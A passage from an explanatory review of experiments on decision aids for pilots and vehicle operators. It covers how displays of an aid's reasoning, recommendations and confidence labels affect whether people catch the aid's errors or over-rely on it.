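The ranking was a weighted sum of scores on several criteria. Falling short of a criterion lowered an airport's score more than exceeding it by the same amount raised it. Pilots could edit the criteria, which could change the ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose the aid requires three tonnes of fuel on landing, adds one point per tonne above that and deducts four per tonne below. The aircraft would land at airport X with four tonnes, which scores 1 point, and at airport Y with 2.5 tonnes, which scores −2. Y is two points ahead on the other criteria combined, so X leads by 1 to 0. If the pilot lowers the requirement to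 two tonnes, X gets 2 points and Y gets 0.5 plus its two-point lead, so Y leads by 2.5 to 2.

Some pilots edited the criteria because they disagreed with them. Others were surprised that their favourite airport was missing from the recommendations, and relaxed criteria until it appeared. They then took its appearance as confirmation, though their own changes had partly caused it. One pilot couldn't get the aid to recommend his choice and reconsidered it, which was arguably a better use of the feature.

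Every pilot handled the same three emergencies. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and 30 of the 32 pilots diverted to Paris Charles de Gaulle, as the aid recommended. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and 31 pilots chose the recommended airport, Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro. They included seven of the eight pilots who had only the table. The researchers had expected pilots to resist this recommendation, because pilots in a preparatory discussion had preferred to stay in Europe.

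The third was the test of flawed advice. A power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But the aid did not take traffic into account, and Hanover was filling up because many other flights would also divert there. The researchers had told pilots that the aid ignored anything not in the table, and they gave the traffic situation to any pilot who asked.

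| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Only the version with recommendations alone differed significantly from the table (p = 0.02, one-sided test). This is some of the most direct evidence that a recommendation can lead experts to miss something they would otherwise have considered. The two pilots in that group who thought of traffic had at first set the recommendations aside and looked for options themselves.

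The case for continuous support is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each version with the table, not with the other versions. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.61 when recommendations are compared with continuous support, and about 0.31 when they are compared with the combined version. The results in the second column are also less stark than those in the first. Two of the pilots who had only the table avoided Hanover for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer, and might have missed the traffic problem too.

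The highlights could also mislead. By making Berlin look worse, they could steer pilots to Hanover even though the aid never recommended it. The aid marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots who had only the table dismissed the wet runway as harmless or didn't mention it. Many of those with highlights also thought the runway was fine but found the red hard to ignore.

Recommendations did not save time compared with continuous support. After the engine failure, pilots with the three fuller versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the table, although the difference for recommendations alone was borderline (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, a difference that was also borderline (p = 0.073). Many pilots with the combined version had already chosen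 Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots without a plan had to verify the recommendation first.

Preparation helped less in the other two emergencies. Dealing with the failed engine took several minutes, and by then the aircraft had flown on and the plan was out of date. Before the Hamburg closure, pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that would force them to land quickly, but the closure left them plenty of time.

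### What pilots wanted to know

In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the aid's main benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information, which even the plain table gave them. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

Only three pilots asked questions such as why the aid had recommended a particular airport, and four asked about the weights. Seventeen asked exactly what the figures covered, such as whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve or whether the flight time included the approach. These questions concern the underlying data. A pilot who wrongly assumes that a fuel figure leaves out the reserve may accept an airport that the aircraft can't safely reach, even if the aid has calculated everything correctly.

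The NASA pilots had complained mainly about the criteria and the algorithm. The displays may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' aid put each criterion at the top of its column, so pilots could see which factors counted and could then ask what the numbers meant.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which draws on the same line of research, reports that pilots said they would not trust an aid blindly but also rejected the idea of reviewing every recommendation. According to the essay, they objected because reviewing a finished answer is an extra task, separate from their own reasoning, and takes more effort as decisions become more complex.

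Some pilots in the Hanover experiment suggested that the aid should wait to recommend an airport until they had chosen one. One compared this to a good captain, who asks for the first officer's view before naming a favourite airport because the first officer will probably agree with a choice the captain has already announced. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a delay. They also tested pilots one at a time, whereas an airliner today has two, and a second pilot might have thought of the traffic in Hanover.

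## Choosing between two vehicles with a more or less reliable aid

The Hanover experiment gave each pilot only one piece of flawed advice, and the simulation by Sadler and colleagues gave none, so neither could show whether people check differently when an aid is often wrong. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have studied this by having people choose between two uncrewed vehicles. In 2023, Gegoff and colleagues varied the aid's reliability and how much of its calculation the display showed.

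### How a missing symbol reveals an error

The operator either accepts the aid's Plan A or chooses the other vehicle, Plan B, based on time, discoverability and fuel. Lower figures are better on all three. The right choice is the vehicle that is better on factors carrying more than half of the total weight. Each map shows four hazards, up to three of which lie on a vehicle's path.

In this invented mission, a storm on the aircraft's path adds 14 minutes to its journey.

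| Factor | Ground vehicle | Aircraft | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (45%) | 40 min | 32 + 14 = 46 min | Ground vehicle |
| Discoverability (45%) | 30 | 45 | Ground vehicle |
| Fuel (10%) | 20 | 15 | Aircraft |

The ground vehicle is the right choice because it is better on factors that carry 90% of the weight. If the aid leaves out the storm, it estimates the aircraft's time at 32 minutes. The aircraft then wins on time and fuel, which together carry 55% of the weight, and becomes Plan A. If the aid accounts for the storm but adds only 10 minutes, it estimates 42 minutes, and the ground vehicle still wins despite the error.

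Gegoff and colleagues compared two displays. Both had a table that labelled each vehicle "Better" or "Poorer" on each factor, and a bar graph of each vehicle's final score. If the aid overlooked the storm, the simpler display would show a bar of 32 for the aircraft's time. To find the error, the operator would have to notice the storm on the map, add 14 to 32 and compare the result with the bar.

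The fuller display also showed how the aid had reached each score. Each bar included the original figure, the amount the aid had added or subtracted, and a symbol for every hazard it had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked a storm, the symbol for it was missing above the bar, and if it had miscalculated one, the number on the symbol was wrong. The operator could therefore compare the graph with the map instead of doing the sum.

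This saves arithmetic, but the operator still has to look in both places. The graph looks normal even when a symbol is missing, so an operator who never checks the map will see no sign of the problem. The fuller display also had a green outline around the bar of the vehicle the aid rated better on each factor. These outlines make the case for the aid's recommendation quicker to read but don't help operators find mistakes in it. Because the simpler display lacked them, the calculation may not account for every difference in results between the displays.

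### What the fuller display changed

The 193 participants were students and members of the local community. They practised 20 missions without the aid and then completed 120 with it. Gegoff and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one display and one reliability level, 65% or 90%, making four groups of 48 or 49. Participants did not know the exact reliability, but their instructions described the 65% aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% aid as "highly reliable" though not perfect. After every mission, they learned whether the aid had been right.

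In each mission, participants also judged whether the aid's information was accurate. An operator who spots an error, such as an overlooked storm, should report that the information is inaccurate, then choose Plan B if the error changes the answer or Plan A if it does not.

The table gives the averages for each display and each aid. A dash means that there was no significant difference.

| Measure | Final scores only | Scores and calculation | 65% aid | 90% aid |
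|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s | 17.2 s | 14.3 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 | – | – |
| Trust (1 to 5) | – | – | 2.30 | 3.14 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 68.7 |

Participants decided faster with the fuller display and found the task less demanding, despite the extra information. Gegoff and colleagues think this is because their display used symbols and bars, whereas most earlier displays explained the aid's reasoning in text.

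With the simpler display, participants who had the 65% reliable aid had a hit rate about one standard deviation lower than those who had the 90% reliable aid, but reliability made no significant difference with the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the calculation let people judge each recommendation separately, so they depended less on the aid's general record. They believe theirs was the first experiment to show that transparency can prevent the extra disuse that comes with an unreliable aid.

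Trust followed a different pattern. Participants trusted the 65% aid much less than the 90% aid, whichever display they had. With the fuller display, they apparently made good use of the 65% aid despite trusting it little. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) introduced the three-level model of transparency in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* and warned there that they did not expect trust to rise with transparency. People who can see how a poor aid works should trust it less.

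The NASA pilots trusted their planner more when the display showed more information, but they had far less opportunity to find out that the planner was wrong. The vehicle experiment's instructions may also have influenced the trust ratings, because participants read a description of the aid's reliability before using it.

### A hit rate that measures two things

A hit in this experiment required both choosing the right vehicle and correctly judging the aid's information. The aid counted as reliable only if its information and its Plan A were both right. Together, these definitions can make disuse look worse than it was.

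Suppose half of the missions with inaccurate information contained harmless errors. A different split would change only the size of the numbers. The 65% aid gave inaccurate information in 42 of 120 missions, so 21 of the errors would be harmless and Plan A would be right in 99 missions. The 90% aid gave inaccurate information in 12 of 120 missions, so six would be harmless and Plan A would be right in 114.

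A participant who accepts Plan A whenever it is right but never notices a harmless error would have a hit rate of 78 out of 99 (79%) with the 65% aid and 108 out of 114 (95%) with the 90% aid. The gap of 16 percentage points would look like disuse, although the participant had not rejected any correct advice.

Gegoff and colleagues partly answered this objection by repeating their analysis on 90 missions that were the same for both aids, including the right answer. They found the same effects or stronger ones, so a difference in the number of harmless errors can't explain the whole result. But some participants may have thought the 65% aid might have made errors when it hadn't, and still chosen Plan A. The fuller display clearly helped people understand what the aid had done, but its effect on disuse in the ordinary sense is less certain.

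These definitions also mean that the simple formula for accuracy does not apply, but the same assumption allows a rough comparison with accepting every recommendation. With the 65% aid, a participant with the fuller display's average hit rate of 94% and a correct rejection rate of 76% would choose the right vehicle in at least 109 missions, compared with 99 for accepting everything. With the 90% aid and a correct rejection rate of 65%, the figures would be at least 111 and 114. The true figure for checking could be higher, because some responses not counted as hits were right choices of vehicle with a wrong judgement about the information. Checking therefore probably led to more right choices than accepting everything with the 65% aid, and may or may not have done so with the 90% aid.

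The experiment had no group that worked without an aid, so it can't show whether participants with the 65% aid did better than they would have alone.

### A third of the wrong advice got through

The display made no significant overall difference to how often participants rejected wrong recommendations. With the 90% aid, they rejected 65% of them when they could see the calculation and 67% when they could not.

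Participants with the fuller display rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the 65% reliable aid, but 65% of those from the more reliable aid. Gegoff and colleagues interpret this difference as misuse of the more reliable aid, which the fuller display did not prevent. They suggest that people looked at the calculation less closely because the aid was usually right.

The evidence for that drop is weak. The reported p-value of 0.02 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. With the simpler display, reliability made no significant difference to correct rejections, and the effect of reliability did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = 0.12). Each participant with the 90% aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, so a single missed error lowered their rate by at least eight percentage points.

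The claim that the calculation produced no visible gain with the 90% aid is better supported, although a study with groups of this size could have missed a true gain of a few points. Chen and colleagues had expected transparency to reduce both misuse and disuse, but here it seems to have reduced only disuse.

The conditions also favoured checking. Participants had 60 seconds for each decision and on average used less than a third of that time when they chose correctly. They had no other task, and they were told exactly how the aid could fail. People who supervise real vehicles have more to do, and the aid may fail in ways nobody has described to them. But experts might read the display more skilfully than these participants, who had only just learned the task.

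### Earlier versions of the task

The choice between Plan A and Plan B comes from experiments on defending a military base with air, ground and sea vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested an aid that recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. Stowers and colleagues later ran a similar experiment. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes both experiments.

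Participants in those experiments had two minutes to plan each mission. During that time they received intelligence or weather reports that the aid did not have, and in three-eighths of the missions these reports made Plan B the better choice. Accepting every recommendation would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time.

The operator had to combine the aid's reasoning with information from elsewhere, much as the pilots had to think of the traffic in Hanover. In the Western Australian task, the aid has all the information but makes a mistake in using it. A missing symbol can reveal that kind of mistake, but not information that is absent from both the map and the aid.

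Mercado and colleagues found that people performed better when the display included the aid's reasoning. Adding projected outcomes and their uncertainty made little further difference to performance but raised trust. The display's design may have limited the benefit, because it put the charts for the two plans one above the other and participants had to compare them feature by feature. For the second experiment, the designers put both plans on one graph.

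Reviewing such experiments for the Australian military, Bhaskara noted that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that in a later experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), for example, more transparency made participants more inclined to agree with the aid, lowered their correct rejection rate and left them less able to tell right advice from wrong. This was a worse result than in the 2023 experiment, where a fuller display only failed to help people catch errors.

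### A drone swarm and a robot in a squad

When Gegoff and colleagues designed their experiment, they knew of only two others that had varied both reliability and transparency. In Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, 32 people worked with a simulated swarm of vehicles. According to Gegoff and colleagues' summary, the swarm's advice was right 70% or 90% of the time, and participants worked with or without an explanation.

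People accepted more right advice with the more reliable swarm, but they also accepted more wrong advice and more often accepted advice without verifying it. Transparency improved their decisions and raised their trust, and its effect did not depend on the swarm's reliability.

Hussein and colleagues also distinguished between trust that came from reliability and trust that came from transparency. People whose trust came from reliability tended to catch fewer errors, while those whose trust came from transparency tended to catch more. This is the best evidence against the idea that transparency only makes people agree with the aid. It suggests that understanding an aid can help a person both trust it and notice when it is wrong. However, these are correlations, and people who paid closer attention may have both understood the swarm better and caught more of its errors.

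In the other experiment, participants watched a simulated squad of soldiers, accompanied by a small robot, and looked for targets (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020, *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*). The robot acted correctly either every time or, as Gegoff and colleagues report, 67% of the time. Neither its reliability nor its transparency affected how many targets participants detected, their workload or their awareness of the situation.

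According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), people who had seen the robot make an error kept rating it as less reliable even when it made no more mistakes. Their ratings recovered slowly, but they remained less confident in their own assessments. Showing the robot's logic raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

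Participants evaluated the robot but did not decide whether to follow its advice, so the experiment did not measure misuse or disuse. Many experiments on transparency have the same limitation. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found that participants responded to proposals from the automation in only six of the studies they reviewed, about a third.

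The lasting loss of trust would matter if people had to follow the robot's advice. An operator who remembers an old error may keep rejecting good advice from an aid that now works well. In the vehicle task, the fuller display seems to have helped people judge the current recommendation despite their low trust. Nobody has tested whether it also helps after an aid stops making errors.

### Six experiments pooled

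In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined six of the Western Australian group's experiments, including two new ones. For each experiment, they took the average difference between the fullest display and a much simpler one that showed only how the aid weighted the factors. They gave more weight to experiments with more precise results and allowed for the true effect to vary between experiments.

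The simpler display here showed neither the final scores nor their calculation, so the pooled results measure the combined benefit of showing both. The 2023 experiment instead compared showing the final scores alone with showing the scores and their calculation.

With the fullest display, people accepted more right advice, decided faster, found the work easier, and rated trust and usability higher. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong (higher sensitivity), but they did not reject wrong advice significantly more often. They also leaned further towards agreeing with the aid.

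People became better at telling right advice from wrong without catching more wrong advice. An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose that with a simple display, people accept 88% of right advice and reject 65% of wrong advice. The table compares three ways a fuller display could change these rates, using the standard formulas for sensitivity (d′) and bias (c).

| What the fuller display does | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
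|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fuller display | 88% | 65% | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Makes people agree more | 94% | 50% | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Helps people discriminate | 91% | 72% | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Does both | 94% | 65% | 1.9 | −0.6 |

The pooled results look most like the last row, where people get better at telling right advice from wrong but also agree more readily, which cancels the improvement in catching errors. More agreement alone would have led people to accept many more errors along with the extra correct advice, while better discrimination alone would have improved their responses to both right and wrong advice.

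This pattern may have a simpler cause than the two separate changes the theory suggests. When the aid is right, every hazard on a path has its symbol and every number matches, so the display gives people good reason to accept the recommendation. When the aid is wrong, one symbol is missing among several correct ones, and people overlook it. The display would then make right advice look better without making wrong advice look worse.

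Results also varied between experiments. In the first of the two new ones, 73 students used an aid that was right 80% of the time. They accepted 88% of its correct advice with the simplest display and 92% with the fullest. Their bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. This is close to the second row of the table, in which people only become more willing to agree with the aid.

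Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that the design of that experiment prevented people from learning to use the fuller display. The two displays alternated unpredictably, and participants had six seconds to study the weights and hazards before they saw any advice. In the second experiment, 88 students used each display for a block of 50 missions, without the preview. Sensitivity did not differ between the displays in the first block of each person's session, but in the last block it was 0.6 standard deviations higher with the fuller display.

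Whether a display informs people or merely reassures them may therefore depend on practice. The comparison between blocks involved only about 30 people per display, so it needs repeating. All six experiments also came from the same research group and used closely related tasks, so the pooled figures are weak evidence about other kinds of decision.

### Too little checking, or a display that persuades?

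Gegoff and colleagues attribute the missed errors to too little checking. People may instead look at the display and find it convincing. Neat bars, exact numbers and green outlines could make a wrong recommendation seem well supported.

The swarm experiment directly supports the first explanation, because participants accepted more advice without verifying it when the swarm was more reliable. The shorter decision times with the 90% aid in the vehicle task also fit this explanation. The shorter times with the fuller display are harder to interpret, since people may have checked less or may have done the same check faster.

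If people miss errors because they don't check enough, giving them a stronger reason to check should help. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) varied the cost of a wrong decision in a similar task and recorded how often people verified the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report that participants stood to lose more of their bonus for a mistake on a high-risk mission, and that they verified more and rejected more wrong advice on those missions. But when Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of bonus in the first of their new experiments, higher risk had no effect on accuracy, so raising the risk is not a dependable remedy.

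Checking may also fail because it takes too much time or attention. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft put people doing the vehicle task under time pressure. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the fuller display did not make up for the harm time pressure did to their decisions. In another experiment, it did not make up for the demands of a second task. Even when a display reduces each check to comparing two symbols, the operator still has to compare them.

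The most informative test removed the recommendation and kept the scores. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. Some students saw no scores, some saw only final scores, and some also saw how those scores were calculated. Students who saw scores also judged whether the information was accurate.

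People were worse at judging the accuracy of the information when the display included a recommendation. Each person's display was otherwise the same in both halves of the experiment, so the scores alone can't account for the difference. The recommendation seems to have made people examine the scores less carefully. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that pilots may stop assessing the situation for themselves once they have a suggested answer.

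The result does not completely separate the two explanations, because participants judged the information after choosing a vehicle. Someone who has just accepted Plan A may be inclined to call the information behind it accurate. That would be a form of persuasion by the recommendation, even if the person had looked carefully at the scores.

Removing the recommendation would not have solved the problem, because students chose the right vehicle more often, and faster, when they had one. The fuller scores significantly improved their choices only when shown with a recommendation. Students without a recommendation examined the information more carefully but made worse use of it, perhaps because they still had to combine the weights with three pairs of scores.

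Persuasion alone cannot explain the pooled results, because it should have lowered the correct rejection rate, as it may have done in the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues. But too little checking does not fully explain why people agree more readily when a display shows more information. Most plausibly, a recommendation makes people examine the scores less, and they then stop checking because the scores look complete.

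Data on where people look could test this account. Gegoff and colleagues proposed tracking participants' eyes, or hiding each piece of information until the participant uncovers it. If participants never look at the storm on the map, a designer could make the comparison harder to skip, for example by drawing a line from each hazard on a path to its symbol on the graph. The line from an overlooked hazard would have no symbol at its end. If participants look at both the storm and the bar and still accept Plan A, the line would help little, and the designer would do better to remove the green outlines or train people to recognise what a missing symbol means.

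## Telling operators when the advice is doubtful

People who chose between two vehicles knew roughly how often the aid made mistakes, but nothing warned them when a particular recommendation was more doubtful than the rest. A display could warn them by showing the conditions that make the aid unreliable, which the 2002 designers proposed as "Conditional Trust". It could also show the aid's confidence, which is its estimated chance that its advice is right.

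An aid may calculate its confidence from those same conditions. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the example of a satellite navigation device. Its confidence could be high when it receives strong signals from many satellites and its maps are less than six months old, and low when it receives weak signals from few satellites and its maps are more than a year old.

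Suppose a navigation device reports 60% confidence in its advice. The driver knows to be careful but doesn't know what might be wrong. If the device instead reports that its maps are two years old, a driver approaching a junction that the city rebuilt last year knows to follow the road signs, and a driver on an old country road can ignore the warning. But drivers need some local knowledge to interpret the age of a map, while anyone can see that 60% is worse than 90%.

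### Showing the conditions

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches and had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the problem, and nine had a command display, which tells the pilot what to do. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially with command displays. A pilot with a status display still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that something is wrong.

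Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014), in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, tested whether information about conditions could reduce such losses. Seventeen participants had to redirect surveillance assets to new tasks at short notice. They replanned the routes manually, with an 80% reliable aid, or with an aid that also displayed contextual information. The demands of the task also varied.

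The contextual display showed the state of factors that affect the reliability of the aid's recommendation. Rovira and colleagues intended it to help operators infer whether the data behind the algorithm were appropriate. In a hypothetical case, an aid might plan a camera drone's route assuming clear skies. If the display shows cloud over one target, the operator knows which part of the plan to doubt and why.

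When the aid was right, participants covered significantly more with their surveillance assets than they did manually. When it was wrong, their performance fell, but it fell less with the contextual display. This supports the 2002 proposal more directly than any of the experiments with vehicles or flights, because the display concerned the aid's reliability and the aid was sometimes wrong. The sample was small, though, and coverage measures the quality of the final routes, so it doesn't show whether participants with the contextual display rejected more wrong advice or accepted it as often and repaired the routes better.

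Operators can also learn about an aid's limits before they start. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told some participants in a simulated ship-navigation task which attributes the aid used to recommend ways of avoiding collisions. These participants followed its advice more often and performed better. But in the US Air Force experiment, people who knew that an aid ignored the risk of detection asked to see more options. Knowing what an aid takes into account can evidently make people rely on it more or check it more, depending on what the aid leaves out.

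*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) cites other work in which information about the decision environment helped people and AI recommenders perform better together. But operators may not use the context they see. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. Without the AI, the history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most valuable, but this relationship reversed when they also saw the AI's prediction.

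The AI did not have the clinical history, so the radiologists were in a similar position to the pilots who forgot about the traffic in Hanover. The radiologists had the missing information in front of them, but still made poorer use of it. The context in the surveillance experiment instead concerned the aid's reliability. A radiologist who reads that a patient recently had surgery has to work out whether this makes the AI's prediction doubtful. If the display showed "this prediction does not account for recent surgery", they would not have to work this out, but the experiment with radiologists did not test such a message.

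### Thirty pilots and a confidence graph

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid to help them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which was 70% according to Price. The other half also saw a graph of the aid's confidence in the current case and the four before it.

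Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Price reports that the pilots without the graph made twice as many errors. They were also more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy.

The reversals suggest that the graph helped pilots both when they first decided whether to accept the advice and afterwards. In the icing task, a pilot can try a response, watch how the aircraft behaves and try something else, whereas in the vehicle task the participant chooses once and then learns the answer. Price notes that the icing task also had no single correct response, because different combinations of control settings could make the aircraft safe.

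The experiment does not show whether the graph distracted pilots from other work. They also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure that occurred once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph added no burden. Price objects that when everyone fails at a task, the results cannot show whether one group had less spare attention.

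*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the aid's advice was right in 89% of cases when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. Many pilots said they did the opposite of any low-confidence advice. They therefore rejected the quarter of that advice that was right, but avoided the three-quarters that was wrong without examining any of it.

Price describes a similar experiment by Spain and Bliss (2009), in which people looked for targets with an aid that displayed high, neutral or low confidence. A target was present in 75% of the high-confidence cases, 50% of the neutral ones and 25% of the low-confidence ones. Participants followed the aid significantly more often when its confidence was high. When the images were poor, they tended to follow the aid if its confidence was high and use their own judgement if it was low. Here too, people could benefit from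 the confidence display without learning anything else about the case.

### Labels that meant 90% and 60%

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave people a less extreme signal in the two-vehicle task. The aid was right in 75% of missions. For 67 of the 131 students, each recommendation carried a label describing the aid as "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". These students learned in training that the labels meant 90% and 60%, and the aid was right at those rates. The other 64 students saw no labels.

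Everyone completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each. The display always showed how the aid weighted the factors, and in half of the missions it also showed the scores and how the aid had calculated them. Each label appeared on 50 missions out of every 100, and the researchers assigned the labels at random within the right and wrong recommendations. Participants therefore couldn't use a label to tell which storm or number to check.

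The labels made no significant overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability. Average sensitivity (d′) was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without. The labels also did not make the fuller display more useful. The fuller display raised sensitivity from 1.83 to 2.13 among participants with labels and from 1.79 to 2.18 among those without.

This was not because people ignored the labels. The next table compares the two kinds of mission for participants who saw them.

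| Measure | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

All the participants' results in the table differed significantly between the labels, except sensitivity (p = 0.29). When the aid was less confident, people rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. They became more suspicious without getting better at telling wrong advice from right.

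The researchers had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt people to look at the aid's calculation, and that the fuller display would then help them catch errors and recognise good advice. People took 1.7 seconds longer with that label, but this is weak evidence that they checked more deeply. The times cover only correct decisions, and about 36% of these were rejections on "somewhat confident" missions, compared with 7% on "highly confident" ones. If rejecting advice takes longer than accepting it, the average would rise even without deeper checking.

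### When it pays to oppose the aid

When both errors are equally bad, an operator with two options and no time to check should take the option the aid didn't recommend only if the aid is right less than half the time. If the aid is right 25% of the time, the other option is right 75% of the time, so the operator should take it. If the aid is right 60% of the time, the operator should accept its advice despite the low confidence, because the other option is right only 40% of the time.

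The effect on overall accuracy is large. To simplify the icing experiment, suppose there are 100 recommendations, 70 with high confidence and 30 with low, and the pilot has two possible responses, only one of which is right. At accuracy rates of 89% and 25%, about 62 of the high-confidence recommendations and 7.5 of the low-confidence ones are right, or about 70 in total. In the vehicle task, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones are right, or 75 in total.

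The table shows how many decisions out of 100 an operator would get right. For operators who check the advice, it uses the rates at which the students with labels accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice.

| What the operator does | Advice right 89% or 25% of the time | Advice right 90% or 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 70 | 75 |
| Accept high-confidence advice and oppose the rest | 85 | 65 |
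| Accept high-confidence advice and check the rest | 85 | 86 |
| Check everything | 85 | 85 |

In the icing example, opposing low-confidence advice adds 15 right decisions, and checking it instead adds less than one more, so nearly all the gain comes from the confidence display. In the vehicle task, opposing low-confidence advice leads to ten fewer right decisions than accepting everything, while checking it adds 11, so the label helps only operators who are willing and able to check.

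This difference in reliability helps explain why McGuirl and Sarter found a benefit where Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft did not. It is probably not the whole explanation, because McGuirl and Sarter's pilots also had more to do and could correct their first response. The comparison does show that "low confidence" is too vague a description of a signal. To predict how a signal will affect decisions, designers need to know how often the advice is right when the signal appears.

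Whether rejecting doubtful advice helps also depends on the number of options. If there are four options and the aid's advice is right 25% of the time, one of the other three is right the remaining 75% of the time. An operator who rejects the advice and picks one of those three at random will also be right 25% of the time, so the pilots' simple strategy would not improve accuracy.

The effect can be the opposite when one kind of error is worse than the other. If accepting wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, accepting 100 recommendations of which 60 are right does 40 × 5 = 200 units of harm, while rejecting them all does 60. An officer deciding whether to fire on an aircraft might reasonably reject advice that is right 60% of the time, even though a driver choosing between two routes should follow advice that accurate.

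### The most the labels could have added

Even perfect use of the 90% and 60% labels would have improved the students' accuracy only slightly. For a given sensitivity, signal detection theory gives the bias that produces the most right decisions when both errors are equally bad:

best c = ln[(1 − r) ÷ r] ÷ d′

Here r is the share of recommendations that are right, and ln is the natural logarithm. With a d′ of 1.85, close to the students' average, the best c is about −0.22 for advice that is right 60% of the time and −1.19 for advice that is right 90% of the time. The students' averages were −0.23 and −0.53, so they treated the "somewhat confident" recommendations almost ideally but were too suspicious of the "highly confident" ones.

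Operators would have made the right choice in about 87.6% of missions with the best bias for each label, and in about 85.9% with the best single bias and no labels. The labels could therefore have added less than two percentage points unless they also helped people find errors. Based on the hit rates and correct rejection rates, the group with labels was actually right about 85% of the time, and the group without labels about 84%.

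The labels might have been more useful for saving effort. On "highly confident" missions, students made the right choice about 88% of the time, slightly less than the 90% they would have got by accepting every recommendation. In every 50 of these missions, they caught about three of the five wrong recommendations but rejected about four correct ones. If they had accepted all the "highly confident" recommendations and checked only the others, they would have done half as much checking and made about as many right choices.

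They would also have accepted all five errors, which would be a poor exchange if a single one could kill someone.

In 20 practice missions before they used the aid, the students chose the right vehicle 82% to 84% of the time, almost as often as they later did with it. They were faster with the aid, taking about 11 seconds for a correct decision instead of 14, but some of that improvement may have come from practice.

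### When the aid is confidently wrong

In the vehicle experiment, the researchers knew the right answers and made sure the labels were accurate. A working aid has to estimate its confidence from the information it has. If it doesn't account for a storm, it may report high confidence in a plan that would be excellent without one. The Hanover recommendation ignored traffic, so a confidence score that used only the aid's own criteria could have been high even when the airport was almost full.

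These are the errors that confidence displays are most likely to hide. The students rejected 74% of wrong recommendations with the "somewhat confident" label but 64% with the other label. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn that this shift is a problem when the aid has missed information or has no access to it. A note that the aid does not consider traffic would still be useful in such a case, because the aid's developers could write it without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

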